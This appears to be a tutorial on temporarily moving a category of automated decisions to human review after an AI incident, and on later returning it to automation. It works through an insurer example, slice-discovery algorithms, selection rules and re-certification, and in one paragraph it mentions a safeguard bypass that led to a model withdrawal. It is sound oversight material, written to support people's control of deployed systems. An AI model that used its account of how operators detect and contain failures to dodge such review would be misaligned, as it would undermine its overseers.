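# Moving a category of decisions to human review after an AI incident, and returning it to automation

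## What targeted human review is, and when it is used

Targeted human review is a temporary response to a harmful mistake by an automated decision system. The organisation that runs the system (the operator) has people make decisions of the kind the system got wrong while engineers repair the fault. The system continues to make all other decisions. The operator returns the work to the repaired system once it has passed a test on that kind of case. The method suits systems that make many separate decisions which the operator can sort by type beforehand, such as rulings on insurance claims, benefit applications or posts on an online platform.

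### The terms, and an insurer as an example

Suppose an insurer's system decides 100,000 claims a month, and it wrongly refuses one because it misread a hospital discharge letter in a foreign language. The refusal is an *incident*, meaning an event in which an automated system's decision caused harm or broke a rule, or nearly did. Definitions differ on whether near misses count. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms, includes near harms, while the EU AI Act's "serious incident" mainly covers harm that has already happened. The wider definition is more useful to an operator deciding which cases to send to people, because a wrong refusal that a clerk happened to catch is evidence of the same fault as one that reached the patient.

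A *failure mode* is a type of error that recurs across cases for the same reason, here the misreading of foreign-language documents. The insurer has received one complaint, but the same misreading may have caused errors in hundreds of claims that nobody complained about. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many. The insurer doesn't have to settle that question if it uses separate terms for the incident and the failure mode.

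The *category* is the set of decisions that the operator moves to human review (machine learning researchers call such a subset a slice). The *selection rule* is the test the operator applies, before the system decides a case, to determine whether the case belongs to the category. The rule can be "claims with a document in a foreign language", for example, but not "claims where the system misread the letter", because nobody knows about a misreading until after the system has decided. *Re-certification* is the test and formal decision by which the operator allows a category to return to automation.

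Suppose the insurer now checks a month of decisions. The system made errors on 400 of the 2,000 claims with a foreign-language document (20%) and on 490 of the other 98,000 claims (0.5%). So 2% of the claims account for about 45% of the 890 errors. The example attributes all 400 errors to the failure mode, although about ten would be expected at the ordinary 0.5% rate. A real insurer would have to estimate these figures from a sample.

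Staff propose three categories. The narrowest covers only claims from the hospital that wrote the letter, which submits 200 a month, all with foreign-language letters. The second covers every claim with a foreign-language document. The widest covers every claim with a scanned document, which includes all the foreign-language ones. A reviewer needs ten minutes per claim.

| Proposed category | Claims a month | Foreign-language errors among them | Capture rate | Review load |
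|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital concerned | 200 | 40 | 10% | 33 hours |
| Claims with a foreign-language document | 2,000 | 400 | 100% | 333 hours |
| Claims with a scanned document | 20,000 | 400 | 100% | 3,333 hours |

The *capture rate* is the share of the failure mode's errors that fall inside the category, and the *review load* is the amount of work the category creates for human reviewers. Based on these figures, the hospital is too narrow a category and scanned documents are too wide.

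The insurer also sets a *restoration bar*, the error rate that the system must demonstrably stay below before the insurer returns the category to automation. The bar is 2%, which allows fewer than 40 errors a month among the 2,000 claims. A 2% rate is a tenth of the present rate but four times the rate on the insurer's other claims.

### Four responses compared

The insurer could also shut the system down, go back to an earlier version of it, or leave it running and watch it more closely.

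| Response | Wrong decisions by the system each month | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full shutdown | 0 | 16,667 hours of review, or 100,000 claims left waiting |
| Return to an earlier version | Unknown until tested; about 890 if the earlier version has the same faults | Loss of later improvements; old faults may come back |
| Human review of foreign-language claims | 490 | 333 hours of review |
| Continued operation with monitoring | 890 | Staff time for monitoring |

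Shutting the system down stops its errors, but most of the decisions it stops are correct, 99,110 a month in the example. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a framework for companies that develop the most capable AI models, argues that shutdown is more likely than a targeted restriction to severely harm the people and businesses that depend on a system. The harm is greater when they depend on it more. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, when hardly anyone had built anything on either. *Deployment Corrections* raises the concern that companies will hesitate longer to withdraw models on which many other products rely.

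Rollback, a return to an earlier version, is the standard first response in software engineering. Mace (2020), in *Generic mitigations*, an essay on handling outages, calls it probably the most common measure of its kind, but says far too many teams believe they have a safe rollback and discover during an outage that they don't. Rollback works when a recent update introduced the fault. If the insurer's system has never read foreign-language letters well, no earlier version will help, so *Deployment Corrections* also includes the option of withdrawing previous versions. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda that covers responses to security incidents, lists rollback to a known-safe version among the tasks of AI providers; companies that only use a model can disable the affected application and talk to the provider. An insurer that rents its model may be in that position.

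Monitoring costs the least, but it doesn't prevent errors by itself, and it misses many of them. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. Those incidents were service failures, so the figure is only a rough guide to wrong decisions. There is reason to expect monitoring to miss more of an insurer's errors, because a wrongly refused claim looks much like a rightly refused one until somebody reads the file. Monitoring alone is defensible where errors are rare, small and easy to correct.

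Human review of the foreign-language claims prevents up to 400 errors for 333 hours of work, or 50 minutes per error. Human review of every claim prevents up to 890 errors for 16,667 hours, or nearly 19 hours per error. Both estimates assume that the reviewers decide correctly, which they will not always do. Reviewing only the foreign-language claims leaves the other 490 errors in place. The insurer already accepted those errors before the incident, and whether it should have is a separate question that the incident may well raise.

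An operator can also use the responses one after another. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes xAI's safety framework, which lets the company shut a system down completely if leaving it running would make a catastrophe materially more likely. The shutdown would last until the company had developed "a more targeted response". Similarly, the insurer might hold back every refusal for a few days while its staff work out what the bad ones have in common.

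### When targeted review is the wrong response

If the insurer knows that one claim went wrong but has no idea why, it can't yet tell which category of claims to send to human reviewers. Mace argues that an operator in this position should start with a broad measure that works without a full understanding of the problem, because the time during which users suffer is the most damaging part of an outage and diagnosis is hard to speed up. Targeted review comes later, when the operator knows which kinds of cases go wrong, but it doesn't need to know how the errors arise inside the model. For example, the insurer can write a rule to send claims with foreign-language documents to reviewers even if its engineers still disagree about whether the translation step or the scanning software is to blame.

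Sometimes an operator knows exactly which cases it wants but cannot pick them out. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how, in June 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages, ending with a worldwide return on July 1, after training a filter to block the safeguard bypass that had prompted the order. This was a government order, which Anthropic disputed, and no human reviewers took over the work, but an operator without a workable selection rule faces the same difficulty. Mace notes the same limit in software, where isolation is no use if a bad stream of work cannot be separated from the others.

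When errors can't be reversed, there is reason to stop the system entirely, even if the operator has identified a plausible category for human review. Any selection rule will miss some cases, and the system will keep deciding those. An insurer can reopen a refused reimbursement and pay it late, but it can't undo the harm to a patient who went without an urgent operation because the system refused approval. Aviation regulators take this approach. In 2019, after two fatal crashes to which flight-control software had contributed, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded every Boeing 737 MAX. Perez points out that it acted on preliminary evidence.

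Targeted review also depends on having enough qualified reviewers. The foreign-language category needs 333 hours a month from people who can read the languages. If the insurer can find only 100 hours, it will review 600 claims a month and another 1,400 will join the queue each month. For someone waiting for money, a long delay may be as bad as a refusal. An insurer without enough reviewers for this category doesn't have enough to process all claims manually either, so its remaining options are a rollback, a narrower category, or a halt in which the affected claims wait.

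### How often organisations limit or pause use

Two studies from 2026 counted responses to real incidents. In *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) pooled 9,705 news articles from three public collections of AI incidents. They used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to extract the countermeasures each article mentioned. The model then gave each of the 6,893 articles (71%) that yielded any countermeasures up to five labels from a set of 32. They checked 300 randomly chosen articles by hand and revised the instructions until they were satisfied with the labels. Changing the instructions moved the share of each category by only 1 to 3%.

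One of the labels, "Usage & Access Limitations", covers organisations that restrict or pause a system in particular contexts, regions or high-risk uses. Another, "System & Feature Restrictions", covers the removal or disabling of a feature or a whole system. The researchers added both because the existing classification, which other researchers had compiled from 13 published frameworks, had no separate category for either. These two and seven other additions received 9,629 of the 23,994 labels, or 40%. That figure is only an upper bound on limiting and pausing use, because the additions also include lawsuits, compensation, staff training and flat denial. The labels are also counted per article, so an incident covered by twenty newspapers can count twenty times as much as one covered by a single newspaper.

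Perez, a law professor, instead counted incidents, using 1,400 entries from the AI Incident Database. He had two language models from rival companies classify each entry independently, under rules fixed in advance, and excluded those in which the AI was incidental to the harm. In 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents (80%), nothing stopped the system. Of the 241 stops, 76 (about 6% of all incidents) came from a decision by the company or another private body, and most of the others came from regulators, courts and infrastructure providers. In 340 of the 972 incidents, somebody could have stopped the system but did not.

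For the 80% figure, Perez does not count a later patch, or a withdrawal after the harm was complete, as a stop, so many of the 972 organisations did respond in some way. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of cases, but some of that agreement would be expected by chance because most cases fall under one heading. The agreement statistic that corrects for chance was 0.46, where 1 is perfect. A stop that quietly averted harm is also less likely to reach a public database. Perez sorts stops by who or what brought them about, not by how much of the system they halted, so neither study gives a rate for human review of a single category.

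Some organisations do confine their response to one category. In January 2026, Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* reported that Google had removed its AI-written search summaries for certain queries about liver tests but kept them for other health searches. Google did not pass the affected queries to people. The category seems to have been too narrow, since IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* reported that slightly reworded queries could still bring up the summaries.

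A report about Amazon comes closer. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which draws on the Financial Times, reports that the company began requiring a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted code changes by junior and mid-level engineers after a series of outages in its online shop. Amazon denied this, telling Fortune (2026) that it requires no such approval, that only one of the incidents under discussion involved AI, and that none involved AI-written code.

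### The steps in order

1. The operator records the incident and chooses a first response, which may be a full stop if the fault could lie anywhere.
2. Staff collect other wrong decisions and look for what they have in common.
3. They write a selection rule that picks out such cases before the system decides them.
4. They try the rule on past decisions to find its capture rate and its review load.
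5. Reviewers take over the cases that the rule selects.
6. Other staff carry out a *look-back*, in which they re-examine decisions that the system made before anyone noticed the incident.
7. Engineers repair the system and let it decide the category's cases without effect, while people still make the decisions that count (*shadow running*).
8. The operator compares the system's answers with *reference decisions*, normally those of reviewers who have not seen the system's output, and establishes whether its error rate lies below the restoration bar.
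9. Whoever holds the authority to do so re-certifies the category or refuses to.
10. The operator returns the cases to the system in stages, and sends them back to people if the errors reappear.

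## Finding what the failed decisions have in common

The insurer knows of one claim that went wrong. Before it can write a selection rule, it has to find out which features of that claim led to the refusal, and whether the system also gets other claims with those features wrong. Staff can investigate the features by rerunning the claim with small changes. To learn about other claims, they need to find more failed decisions. If those have nothing obvious in common, staff can use software that searches for groups of cases with a high error rate.

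### Replaying the first failed claim

Staff should save everything that went into the decision straight away, because some of it may change or disappear within days:

- the inputs, including the hospital letter as the customer sent it and not just the text that the system extracted from it
- the version of the system, including its instructions and settings, such as the score below which it refuses a claim
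- the documents that the system retrieved, such as the policy terms, in the wording they had that day
- the logs of the steps in between, such as the scanner's text and the translation.

If any of these is missing, a replay may test something other than the original decision. For example, if the insurer has since rewritten the policy terms, an approval on replay may be due only to the new terms. An insurer that rents its model should also ask the supplier how long the old version will stay available.

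Engineers then run the saved claim through a separate copy of the system that can't send letters or make payments. They should run it many times, because a system built on a language model can give different answers to the same file. If it refuses the claim in, say, 18 of 20 runs, the engineers can then change one feature at a time and see which change alters the result.

| Change to the claim | Refusals in 20 runs |
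|---|---|
| None | 18 |
| Letter translated into the insurer's own language | 1 |
| Scan replaced with typed text in the original language | 11 |
| Name of the hospital changed | 18 |
| Amount claimed halved | 17 |

Translating the letter removes nearly all the refusals. Changing the hospital's name or the amount makes no difference beyond chance. Typing out the letter removes some refusals, so scan quality seems to matter too. An engineer can use the logs to help separate the two causes, by correcting the scanner's text by hand and running only the later steps. If the system still refuses the claim, something after the scanning is also at fault.

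Changing one feature often changes others. Translating the letter, for example, also alters its length, its wording and perhaps the order of day and month in its dates. To check whether the wording caused the refusals, someone can reword the letter in its original language and run it again. If the refusals continue, the wording was probably not the reason.

The test shows that the language mattered in this claim, but not how often it matters in others. To find out, engineers can take claims that the system approved correctly, translate their letters into the foreign language, and count how many it now refuses. It will probably refuse only a minority, since it decides 80% of its foreign-language claims correctly. A foreign language makes an error more likely, but some further detail, perhaps an abbreviation, probably determines which letters the system misreads. The engineers will want to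 find that detail so they can repair the system.

### Appeals, complaints and overrides

The easiest further cases to find are decisions somebody has already questioned through an appeal, a complaint, or an override, in which an employee replaced the system's decision. But these cases are a biased sample of the errors. Customers appeal refusals but rarely overpayments. Employees can only override decisions they see, and people who can't read a refusal letter are less likely to appeal.

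Suppose the insurer hears about 20% of its ordinary errors but only 5% of those on foreign-language claims. Each month it would learn of 98 ordinary errors and 20 foreign-language ones. Foreign-language claims would make up 17% of the known errors, although they account for 45% of all errors. Uneven reporting can also overstate a group's share of errors. If a newspaper reports on the hospital that wrote the first letter, its patients will complain more, and staff may conclude that the hospital is the problem.

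A random sample of decisions doesn't have this bias, but it contains few errors. Reviewing 1,000 randomly chosen claims would take 167 hours and find about nine errors, four among the 20 or so claims with a foreign-language document and about five among the other 980. That is too few to show a pattern. It therefore works better to use complaints to suggest what the failed claims share, and then check the suggestion against a random sample.

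### What the search algorithms look for

Researchers call the automated search for such groups slice discovery. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, define the problem as follows. The inputs are a trained model and a set of cases, each with its correct answer. The cases contain hidden groups, each of which matches a concept that an expert in the field would recognise. The model does badly on a group S if

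average score inside S < average score outside S − ε

where the score could be accuracy and ε is a margin that the user chooses. The output is a set of functions. Each function, written ψ, takes a case together with its correct answer and returns 1 if the case belongs to the group it describes and 0 if it doesn't. A method succeeds if every hidden group S has a function ψ for which

P(case belongs to S | ψ = 1) > β

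where β is a threshold such as 0.8. In other words, most of the cases that the function picks out must really belong to the group.

This definition differs from what the insurer needs in two ways. It lets the function use the correct answer, which a selection rule can't do, so somebody has to turn the group into a description that staff can apply. It also sets no minimum for how much of the group the function must find. A function that picked out only ten of the 2,000 foreign-language claims and nothing else would count as a complete success, even though its capture rate would be tiny.

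### Searching recorded attributes

If the insurer's database already records the language, the hospital and the type of document, software can simply try combinations of these. Slice Finder, which Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, introduced, does this for conditions such as "country = Germany and gender = male". It compares the model's average loss (a measure of how wrong its predictions are) on each group with its average loss on all other cases. A group has to pass two tests. Its effect size, the difference between the two averages relative to the spread of the individual losses, has to exceed a threshold:

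effect size = √2 × (loss in group − loss outside) / √(variance in group + variance outside)

A significance test also has to show that chance is an unlikely explanation. Slice Finder lists groups with fewer conditions first, and orders groups with the same number of conditions from largest to smallest.

The significance test needs a correction because the software tries so many groups. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, eight tests have a 34% chance of at least one, and a real search may run thousands. Slice Finder sets an allowance for false alarms, which every test reduces and every discovery partly restores.

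Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, object that Slice Finder can hide the worst groups. Once "foreign-language document" has passed, it won't go on to report "foreign-language document and handwritten", even if the system gets most of those wrong. It also offers no guarantee that it finds the worst groups. SliceLine instead gives every group a score:

score = α × (error rate in group / overall error rate − 1) − (1 − α) × (all cases / cases in group − 1)

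The first part raises the score of groups with a high error rate, and the second lowers the score of small groups. The user sets the weight α between them. Trying every combination would take too long, but adding a condition never increases a group's size or its total error. SliceLine can therefore calculate the highest score that any smaller group within a given group could reach, and skip them all if that score is too low. In *SliceLine*'s experiments, this was fast enough for an exact search of data too large for one computer's memory. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) describes the search as starting with single attributes, then moving to pairs, and so on up to a depth that the user sets.

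The figures below show both measures for the insurer's three proposed categories. Each error counts as 1 and each correct decision as 0, with the ordinary 0.5% error rate assumed for scanned documents in the insurer's own language.

| Group | Claims | Error rate | Effect size | SliceLine score at α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital concerned | 200 | 20% | 0.66 | None (too small) |
| Foreign-language document | 2,000 | 20% | 0.68 | 14.4 |
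| Scanned document | 20,000 | 2.45% | 0.16 | 1.2 |

Chung and colleagues used an effect size of 0.4 as the threshold in several of their experiments. At that threshold, Slice Finder would report the foreign-language claims first and the hospital second, and leave out the scanned documents. SliceLine would leave out the hospital, because by default it skips groups with fewer than 1% of the cases. It would rank foreign-language claims far above scanned ones.

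At α = 0.5, the default in the published pseudocode, no group can score above zero, because no group can contain more than all of the errors. The foreign-language claims score above zero only if α is more than about 0.70.

Chung and colleagues tested Slice Finder on census records of 30,000 people, from which a model predicted whether income exceeded $50,000, and on 984 card transactions, half of them fraudulent. Because nobody knew the model's true weak spots in the census data, the researchers created some by choosing groups at random and flipping their members' correct answers with 50% probability. The search through combinations found these groups more accurately than a decision tree did, partly because a decision tree can't return overlapping groups. Clustering similar records did much worse, and its clusters had an average effect size of about zero, so similar cases don't necessarily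 fail together.

The search also worked on small samples. With 1/128 of the census records, its results agreed closely with those from the full data (0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). That would help an insurer whose reviewers can establish the correct answer for only a fraction of its claims.

Sagadeeva and Boehm left out the significance test. They argue that setting a large minimum group size and having a person inspect the results make false discoveries unlikely. That is reasonable for a group of 2,000 claims, but much less so for a group of 32, the minimum SliceLine allows in small datasets.

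### Searching images and text

A search of recorded attributes can't find a group defined by an attribute nobody recorded. For example, the insurer's database may have no field for a document's language. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) showed that language models can now fill in such fields from a description in words, but staff must first think to ask about language. Other methods work directly from the images or texts.

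Domino, the method that Eyuboglu and colleagues developed, has three steps.

1. *Embedding.* A neural network turns each case into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar cases get similar numbers. Domino uses networks that researchers have trained on images paired with text. A picture of a dog and the words "a dog" therefore end up close together.
2. *Mixture model.* Domino assumes that every case belongs to one of several groups. Each group has its own typical embedding, its own mix of correct answers and its own mix of model predictions. An algorithm adjusts the groups until they make the observed data as likely as possible. Because the answers and predictions count as well as the embeddings, a group tends to contain errors of one kind, such as healthy patients whom the model classed as ill. A setting determines how much weight they get relative to similarity.
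3. *Description.* Domino averages the embeddings in a group and subtracts the average for the most common class in it, which leaves what is unusual about the group. From a list of thousands of phrases, it returns the one whose embedding matches best.

An example from the paper shows why this is useful. Models that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays can come to rely on the drain that doctors insert as treatment. They then miss collapsed lungs in patients who don't have a drain yet, who most need a diagnosis. If hospital records don't include whether an X-ray shows a drain, a search of recorded attributes would miss this group.

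Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 combinations of a dataset, a model and a known weak group, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They built one of three faults into each combination: a type of case was rare in the training data, a misleading feature tended to appear with the correct answer, or some training answers were wrong. Domino identified 36% of the weak groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, its top-ranked phrase named the group correctly in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the fault.

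Domino thus missed nearly two thirds of the groups, although every dataset contained one. If the insurer runs such a search and finds nothing, it has learned very little. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that a tool like theirs could give its users a false sense of security. A much simpler method, which just sorted cases by their correct answer and the tested model's prediction, did better than Domino's mixture model when the fault was a misleading feature.

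### Grouping errors by their cause

Domino groups cases that look alike to a neural network. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, argue that errors belong together if they are "wrong for the same reason", and they look for the reason in the training data. Their method, InfEmbed, estimates how the model's loss on a test case would change if engineers removed one training example and trained the model again. Nobody has to retrain anything, because a formula gives an approximate answer:

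influence of training example a on test case b = (gradient at a)ᵀ H⁻¹ (gradient at b)

A gradient describes how the loss on an example changes as the model's parameters change, and H describes how the gradients change. Each test case has one influence value for every training example, so it may have millions. InfEmbed compresses these values into a short list, of 100 numbers in most of the experiments, and clusters test cases with similar lists. Engineers can then look up the training examples that increased a cluster's errors the most.

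Wang and colleagues applied InfEmbed to a model that sorts news articles into four subjects. It found 45 business articles that the model had all classed as world news, apparently because they mentioned countries. It also found 139 articles, nearly all labeled "science and technology" in the data, that the model had mostly classed as business. These were about technology companies, and Wang and colleagues suspected that the labels were wrong. The insurer should likewise consider that a group of apparent model errors may be mistakes by the people who decided the right answers.

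The best group for repairing a system isn't always the best one for deciding which cases people should review. For example, another cluster came from an image classifier that confused vine snakes and analogue clocks with other things. The training examples responsible showed clock hands, which look like thin snakes. Knowing this helps an engineer repair the classifier, but an operator would struggle to turn "vine snakes and clocks" into a category for human review that also covered the next object with the same problem.

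In a test on artificial images with planted weak spots, InfEmbed found 91% of the weak spots, compared with 85% for PlaneSpot, the best of the earlier methods, and 64% for Domino. But 15% of InfEmbed's discoveries were false, compared with 7% for each of the other two. InfEmbed can't find a type of error that doesn't occur in the test cases. It also needs the model's parameters and training data, while Domino needs only the model's answers, so an insurer that rents its model probably can't use InfEmbed.

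### Measuring whether a group holds together

In most of these tests, researchers scored a method by whether it recovered groups they had labelled in advance, but an insurer has no such labels. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, propose a measure that doesn't require them. They link each case to its nearest neighbours in embedding space and count the links between members of a group. A group with many links per member is compact, and they expect its members to have something recognisable in common.

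Their search method uses the measure directly. It gives each case a weight w between 0 and 1 and chooses the weights that maximise

Σ wᵢ × lossᵢ + λ × Σ wᵢwⱼ × linkᵢⱼ

The first sum is high when the group contains serious errors, and the second is high when its members are close to each other. The user sets λ, which balances the two sums, and the maximum size of the group, so the insurer can't infer from the group's size how widespread the failure is. Because the method needs only a loss for each case, it also works for tasks other than classification. For example, it found a group of night-time street images in which a detector recognised pedestrians much less reliably than usual.

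Yu and colleagues also tried the method on a model that detects toxic online comments. The model recognised 61.2% of toxic comments overall but only 25.2% of those in the subset that the method found. They gave ChatGPT ten comments from the subset and ten toxic comments from the whole dataset and asked for the main difference. ChatGPT answered that the comments in the subset defended marginalised groups, and the researchers then checked this answer. The model seems to have treated defending these groups as a sign that a comment wasn't toxic.

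The InfEmbed and compactness papers each compare their own method with Domino on photographs from the same benchmark. The table shows the share of each method's ten most confident choices that belonged to the weak group.

| Fault in the training data | Domino, in the InfEmbed test | InfEmbed | Domino, in the compactness test | Compactness method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare type of case | 40% | 65% | 52.5% | 61.1% |
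| Misleading feature | 45% | 55% | 36.2% | 47.4% |
| Wrong training answers | 60% | 67% | 51.7% | 60.6% |

Both new methods beat Domino, but Domino's results differ by 8 to 13 percentage points between the two tests. The compactness test used only the 886 of 1,235 combinations that are publicly available. The table doesn't establish that InfEmbed is better than the compactness method, because nobody ran them under the same conditions. Yu and colleagues also report that their method scores highest on compactness, but that is weak evidence because the method is designed to maximise compactness.

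### Naming the attributes first

*HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) starts with descriptive attributes and uses them to form groups, whereas Domino forms groups and then describes them. A language model that can read images proposes attributes that might cause errors, such as the pose of the main object, background clutter or image sharpness. The model then labels every image with a value for each attribute, and the software searches the combinations in much the same way as SliceLine, so every group comes with a description. For a group defined by three attributes, such as "white, sitting, indoors", the search ran about 115 times faster than trying every combination.

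For the insurer, a description such as "foreign language, handwritten, more than three pages" would be close to a selection rule. The approach can also be used to guess at errors that haven't happened yet. HiBug2 takes a group on which the model does badly, replaces one of the values that define it with a similar one, and predicts that the model will do badly on the new group too. Performance on the predicted groups was 7.6% below the model's overall level for image classification and 64.6% below it for object detection.

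HiBug2 can return too many groups. It found 1,086 weak groups for one model that only had to tell apart five kinds of bear. A group needed only ten images, and it counted as weak if the model's accuracy on it was more than 20 percentage points below the overall figure. If a model were right 78% of the time on every kind of image, about one in twenty groups of ten images would still count as weak by chance. Chen and colleagues describe no correction for this, so an operator would have to check a group before acting on it.

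The newer *CB-SLICE* (2026) also starts from concepts that people can name. It forms groups from a model's predictions of those concepts, using a mixture model like Domino's. On a task with handwritten digits, its groups predicted the concepts up to about 10 percentage points more accurately than those from a simpler linear method.

These experiments mostly used models that sort inputs into classes or locate objects in pictures. Many newer systems are agents, which are language models that work through a task in several steps and use other software to do it. An insurer using an agent could record attributes from the agent's logs, such as which documents it retrieved or which program returned an error, and search those like any others. The success rates above don't measure how well that would work.

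### Whether people draw the right conclusion from a group

Except with HiBug2, a person usually has to look at the group and say what its members share. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether 15 computer science students with some experience of machine learning could do this. The model detected objects in everyday photographs, and the study used five kinds of object: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli.

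The researchers prepared 60 groups of photographs: 20 from Domino, 20 from PlaneSpot and, as a baseline, 20 random selections of photographs in which the model had missed the object. Each student saw 12 groups, with up to 20 photographs from each, without knowing which method had produced them. For every group, the student described the kind of photograph on which the model seemed to do badly, marked the photographs that fitted the description and rated how hard the description was to write. Three students described each group, for a total of 180 descriptions.

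Johnson and colleagues then checked each description by collecting up to 40 photographs that fitted it, whether or not the model had got them right. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on these was at least 20 percentage points lower than on photographs of that object in general. They found enough photographs (at least 15) for 136 of the descriptions.

| Source of the group | Correct descriptions | Photographs fitting the description, out of 20 |
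|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Overall, 51% of the descriptions were correct. Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant, but PlaneSpot's was not. The students found the groups from both methods easier to describe than the random errors. But all three students gave the same description for only 25% of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, and all three gave different descriptions for 30%.

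Most importantly, how well a description fitted the group was almost no help in predicting whether the model really did badly on that kind of photograph. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs matched a description, it was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of groups from the two methods.

The study was small, and students describing giraffes may do worse than claims staff reading familiar documents. The 44 descriptions that the researchers couldn't check may also have been more unusual than the rest. But the main result follows from how the algorithms choose their cases, so it doesn't depend on the students' expertise.

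### Why a good description can be wrong

Johnson and colleagues' suggested explanation is that the algorithms look for cases the model got wrong, so they return the failures of a certain kind and leave out many of the successes. If a model misses five of 100 photographs of giraffes behind trees, an algorithm may put those five in a group. "Giraffes behind trees" then describes the group perfectly, even though the model gets 95% of such photographs right. Because cases are selected partly for the model's errors, the error rate in the group overstates the error rate on all cases that fit the description.

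People who read only failed decisions make the same mistake without any algorithm. Of the insurer's 890 errors a month, 490 (55%) involve a scanned document and 400 (45%) involve a foreign-language one. Someone with a pile of failed claims would notice that scanned documents are the more common feature. But scanned documents are common among all claims, and the system gets only 2.45% of them wrong. The calculation that corrects for this is

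error rate with a feature = share of errors with the feature × overall error rate / share of all cases with the feature

This gives 45% × 0.89% / 2%, or about 20%, for foreign-language claims, and 55% × 0.89% / 20%, or about 2.45%, for scanned documents. Only the first number in each calculation can be worked out from the failed claims alone.

The insurer can check a description by drawing a random sample of claims that fit it, regardless of how the system decided them. The sample should come from a different period than the claims used in the search. With 200 foreign-language claims, reviewers would need 33 hours and should find about 40 errors. That would put the true error rate between roughly 14% and 26%, far above the usual 0.5%. If they found only one or two errors, the description would be wrong or much too broad, however well it fitted the original failures.

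### What a group justifies

The insurer can justify sending a group of cases to human reviewers for a short time before checking whether it has described the group correctly. If the foreign-language description is wrong, the insurer wastes some of its 333 hours of review a month. If the description is right, the system will make about 13 more errors each day the insurer waits. The check takes 33 hours, so the insurer can start it alongside the review and stop reviewing the category if the sample doesn't support the description.

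Finding a group that passes the check doesn't show that the remaining claims are safe. The methods miss many weak groups, and the insurer's known errors don't include those affecting customers who never complained. Passing the check also doesn't mean that any particular decision in the category is wrong. Reviewers who expect an error in every file may start to overturn good decisions.

The failed claims used to identify the group are also a poor test of a repair. They were collected because the system got them wrong at least once, and a system whose answers vary will get some of them right on a second run even if nothing has changed. If the system wrongly refuses a claim in half of all runs, a single replay after an ineffective repair still has an even chance of approving it.

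## Writing the rule that selects cases

Once a random sample has confirmed that the system does badly on foreign-language claims, the insurer has to write a test that software can use to identify those claims as they arrive. A suspected cause, such as "the system misreads abbreviations in foreign discharge letters", can't serve as the test because nobody can sort new claims by it.

The rule has to select cases before a decision takes effect, using data the insurer already holds, and it can't depend on knowing the right answer. "Claims that the customer appeals" fails because customers appeal after the decision. "Claims from patients who don't speak our language" is useless if nobody records which language patients speak. The rule may use the system's provisional answer, as long as the insurer hasn't sent the customer a decision. For example, "foreign-language claims that the system proposes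 to refuse" is a valid rule. It sends fewer claims to human review than a rule covering all foreign-language claims, but it misses wrong approvals.

| Kind of rule | The insurer's version | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded field | The document's language is not the insurer's own | A field that is present and correct | Empty or wrong entries |
| Similarity | The letter resembles one from a known failure | Confirmed failures | Failures that look different |
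| Written criterion | A language model answers a yes-or-no question about the claim | A precise question | Misreadings by the model |
| Low confidence | The system's score is below a threshold | A score that is lower when the answer is wrong | Confident errors |

### Recorded fields, and what to do when they are empty

A rule based on a recorded field needs almost no resources to run, gives the same result every time, and is easy to explain to an auditor. Developers rely heavily on such rules. In the 20 most popular text projects on ZenoHub, a site for sharing model evaluations, Yang and colleagues found that developers defined nearly all their groups by existing labels or simple computations such as text length.

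When no field records the category, the rule can search for keywords instead, but it may miss many cases. In a set of hotel reviews, Yang and colleagues found that the word "location" picked out only 5.9% of the reviews about location. A longer pattern, which included "neighborhood", "walk" and "far from", found 65%. They wrote that pattern after reading 30% of the reviews it was meant to find, so it would probably do worse on new ones.

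Even a good field is sometimes empty, and software may then leave the case out without warning. In SQL, the standard database language, comparing an empty field with a value gives neither true nor false. A filter for "language is not English" therefore skips every claim with no recorded language, and the automated system keeps deciding those claims.

Empty fields are also unlikely to be random. Language-detection software fails more often on bad scans, handwriting and unfamiliar scripts, and the insurer's system probably makes more errors on the same documents. Suppose the field is empty for 1,000 claims a month, and 300 of those contain a foreign-language document. If the rule leaves out claims with an empty field, the system will make about 60 errors on those 300, or more if they are harder than usual.

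For this reason, claims with an empty field should go to a person by default. A full review of all 1,000 would take 167 hours, but a clerk who takes 30 seconds per claim to fill in the language can sort them in about eight hours. Only the 300 foreign-language claims then need a full review. If the field is empty for a third of all claims, this default does not work, and the insurer needs a better way of filling in the field before it can use the rule.

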